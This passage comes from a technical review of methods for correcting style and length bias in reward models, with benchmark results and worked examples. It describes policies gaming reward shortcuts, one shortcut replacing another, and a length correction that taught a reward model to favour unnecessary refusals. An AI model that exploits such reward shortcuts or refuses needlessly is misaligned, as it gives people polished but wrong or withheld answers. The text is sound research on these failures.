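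The K term pushes the model toward a larger score gap on style-matched pairs, so it works in the same direction as adding hard negatives. But its effect is small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, which increases the training signal from a pair by at most 11%. Most of PRISM's effect probably comes from R.

A PRISM reward model built on Llama 3 8B scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method on the same base model. On RM-Bench, a PRISM model's scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary reward model's correlated strongly with length. Yet the PRISM model got 90.6% of Easy pairs right and only 46.9% of Hard ones, so it still relied heavily on style.

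Both findings can be true if the correlation mixes responses to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 1 and 2, and another has answers of 200 and 300 words that score 0 and 1. The longer answer scores higher both times, but the correlation between length and score is zero. Since the Bradley-Terry loss ignores constants added to all the scores for one prompt, a model can use them to reduce R without changing any ranking. A penalty based on differences between responses to the same prompt would not be affected by these constants.

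### Correcting a finished reward model

BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues whose starting scores on style conflicts appeared earlier, edits only the final layer's weights w. A small added network first learns how seven attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, appear in the reward model's representations. For each attribute, the method finds the direction C in which the representation changes along with the attribute, and computes

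w′ = w − λ · (w · C / ‖C‖²) · C.

When λ is 1, this removes everything the score gains or loses along C. For each new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most affect the scores, without using data on which responses people preferred.

In the small reward model with both weights at 1, C is (0, 1) if content and style are unrelated, and the edited weights are (1, 0). If better answers tend to have more style, C might be (0.5, 1), and the edited weights become (0.4, −0.2). The score then no longer varies with style on average, but only because the penalty for style cancels the credit for the content that usually accompanies it. BiasReducer limits this risk by choosing λ so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls only slightly.

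Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, another test of superficial preferences. It also rose from 32.8% to 50.8% on the test built from Chatbot Arena data. That test contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. The main results don't include Easy scores, which would show whether the edits had introduced a preference for plain answers.

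The trained policies give better evidence. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. A judge model rated the quality of its answers at 4.53 out of 10 with the edited reward model and 4.29 with the original. Llama-3.2-3B's answers were also shorter with the edited reward model, and about as good.

Another method corrects the reward model while it is scoring. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* identifies neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and sets them to their median values, which affects fewer than 2% of the neurons. For a reward model with two billion parameters, the Hard score rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and the Easy score fell from 86.7% to 86.2%. For a larger one, FsfairX, the Hard score fell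 from 49.8% to 49.0%. The method avoids a large loss on Easy pairs but corrects little of the bias.

### When a correction reverses the shortcut

*Patterning in Practice* reweights training pairs by their estimated effect on RM-Bench. The researchers first train a reward model and sample many slightly altered copies of it. If copies with a lower loss on one training pair also tend to have a lower loss on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve the Hard score. This estimated effect is the pair's susceptibility. The researchers then solve for the smallest set of weight changes expected to raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, and retrain the model. About 5% of the weights come out negative, and the researchers swap the labels on those pairs.

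In one run with Gemma 2 9B, this raised the Hard score from 42.0% to 54.3% and lowered the Easy score from 87.6% to 74.0%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 74.0% to 72.5%. Over five runs, the Hard score rose by 14.2 points on average. The weights were set using RM-Bench, so the gain does not show how well the method would work on a benchmark that was not used to set them.

The researchers also tried weights based only on how much longer the chosen response was. The Hard score jumped to 72.0%, but the Easy score collapsed to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell to 64.6%. The table compares these results with other corrections:

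| Correction and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | 91.3% → 91.1% | 74.4% → 78.2% | 41.3% → 50.0% |
| Length calibration, GRM 2B | 86.7% → 69.5% | 71.5% → 70.2% | 45.7% → 67.0% |
| Length calibration, FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 49.8% → 80.1% |
| Susceptibility weights, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 74.0% | 70.0% → 68.7% | 42.0% → 54.3% |
| Length-only weights, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 46.3% | 70.0% → 66.7% | 42.0% → 72.0% |

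Removing only the style bonus would bring all three scores close to the old Normal score. Length calibration, which estimates how much of a score is due to length and subtracts that amount, came close to this with GRM 2B. With FsfairX and with the length-only weights, the Hard score ended more than 20 points above the Easy score, so these models had learned to prefer the plainer response. In the bell-curve model of the three scores, the style bonus for Gemma 2 9B fell from about 0.68 to 0.27 with susceptibility weights and to −0.34 with length-only weights.

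The length-only formula explains the reversal. It gives a pair zero weight when its length gap (chosen minus rejected) is about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Between 0.4 and one standard deviation above average, the weight is negative, so the researchers swapped the labels and trained the model to prefer the shorter response. They describe this as an untuned comparison, and a milder version might have worked better.

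The susceptibility weights also caused a reversal, but only in one part of RM-Bench. For harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the right response is to answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy pairs and rose from 74.9% to 89.1% on Hard ones, averaged over five runs. The Easy and Hard scores ended up almost equal on chat prompts, and the style bias hardly changed on code. An overall average can therefore hide opposite biases in different subjects.

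The researchers traced much of this side effect to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 cut the fall on Easy pairs from 44.1 to 13.3 points without reducing the overall gain on Hard pairs. The longer answers in these pairs really were better, so the correction for length had taught the model to favour unnecessary refusals.

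### Reward bias substitution

A correction can also leave a policy with a different shortcut. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study corrections that target one feature, such as length. In their basic example, they measure how strongly the score depends on the feature in a test dataset and subtract that part from the score. In the same dataset, the corrected score has no linear dependence on the feature, and its dependence on other features is unchanged. But a policy trained against the corrected score writes different answers from those in the dataset, and the features may be related differently in those new answers.

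Suppose that longer answers from the starting policy tend to express less confidence, with a correlation of −0.5. Let both features follow a joint bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and set β to 1. If the reward gives them weights of w_L and w_C, training the ideal policy changes their averages by

length: w_L − 0.5 · w_C

confidence: w_C − 0.5 · w_L.

With w_L = 1 and w_C = 0.5, length rises by 0.75 and confidence doesn't change, because the length reward lowers confidence by as much as the confidence reward raises it. Removing the length reward makes length fall by 0.25 and confidence rise by 0.5. If the two features were uncorrelated in the starting policy's answers, confidence would rise by 0.5 with or without the length reward.

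Lamparth and colleagues call a correction successful if the true reward rises and no other spurious feature changes. If the true reward rises but another spurious feature also changes, they call the success "contaminated". If another spurious feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise, they call the result bias substitution. If the true reward falls and no other spurious feature changes, they call it overcorrection. They also have a category for corrections that change neither the true reward nor any other spurious feature.

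Their first theorem is that these outcomes can't always be distinguished by scores on a fixed dataset. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test data but different starting policies. Every benchmark score is the same in all four, even if the benchmark can use the true reward, but the trained policies end in success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to RM-Bench too. The second theorem is that comparing policies trained before and after the correction is enough to distinguish the outcomes, if the comparison measures the true reward and all the other spurious features. In practice nobody has a complete list of those features, so a test can rule out substitution only among the ones it measures.

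The researchers looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. They ran each setting four times. From no penalty to the strongest one, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. Confidence also predicted correctness less well, as its AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

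Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The rise in confidence may not have caused the loss of accuracy, however. A policy trained to be brief may leave out working or context that would have helped it reach the right answer.

The same paper tested an existing length calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled all prompts. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after calibration, and on grade-school maths problems all five favoured longer ones. This is the problem with pooled correlations described for PRISM. When the calibrated models picked the best of several answers, the AlpacaEval win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others.

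Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward bias. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new shortcut replacing the old one, and the rest did not measure whether the policy improved. None reported enough to establish success by Lamparth and colleagues' definition. That standard is demanding, and a correction that doesn't meet it may still have worked.

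The inference-time study shows a weaker sign of substitution. When a policy was trained on GRM 2B's preferences, two corrections for length raised its average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.62 with one and 0.66 with the other. However, the corrected preferences did not favour exclamation marks more than the original preferences did, and the same corrections had no such effect with FsfairX.

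### What this implies for matched negatives

Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward, not the negatives, so applying their result to hard negatives requires a further inference. If negatives matched on length reduce a reward model's length weight from 1 to 0, the arithmetic for the policy is the same as if a developer had subtracted the length reward. In the example, confidence would rise by 0.5 in both cases.

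Matching can also strengthen a different shortcut in the reward model itself. Suppose the small reward model has confidence as a third feature, and each chosen response is better in content by 1, longer by 2 and more confident by 1. Starting from zero, the weights on content, length and confidence grow in the ratio 1:2:1. When the score gap reaches 3, they are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. If the negatives match the chosen responses in length, the weights at the same gap are 1.5, 0 and 1.5. The content weight triples, as expected from the argument for hard negatives, but so does the confidence weight. Robinson and colleagues found a similar trade-off between features in image encoders.

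Matching negatives on length and formatting alone is therefore risky if wrong answers differ from right ones in tone, as they would if the policy hedges when it doesn't know the answer. Before training, developers can check whether confidence, sycophancy and other unmatched features predict the label. They can then balance those features across the dataset, or add tied pairs that differ in them.

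### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare hard negatives with these remedies, researchers would start from the same base model, prompts and chosen responses, and check the labels with equal care. They would give each method similar amounts of training and tuning, and test it on benchmarks that none of the methods had used. A useful design would test random negatives and hard negatives, each with and without a remedy such as DynaCF. This would show whether the remedy improves results beyond hard negatives alone or cancels their benefit by giving them too little weight.

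None of the six studies makes this comparison. Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer experiments come closest, because they apply different remedies to the same five reward models. BiasReducer raised the average Hard score by 8.3 points, compared with 4.2 for further training with RRM's added pairs and 2.0 for training on pairs made by changing stylistic attributes. But neither set of pairs was designed to supply polished wrong answers like the Sydney sentence, and BiasReducer could use the benchmark's unlabelled responses to choose its edits. Crome trained on answers with deliberate errors, but its developers did not compare it with these remedies.

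The comparison should also include policies trained against each reward model, from at least two starting policies, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. Researchers would need to measure the accuracy, length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy of the policies' answers. An improvement on Hard pairs would matter little if the policy had only replaced long wrong answers with short, confident wrong ones.
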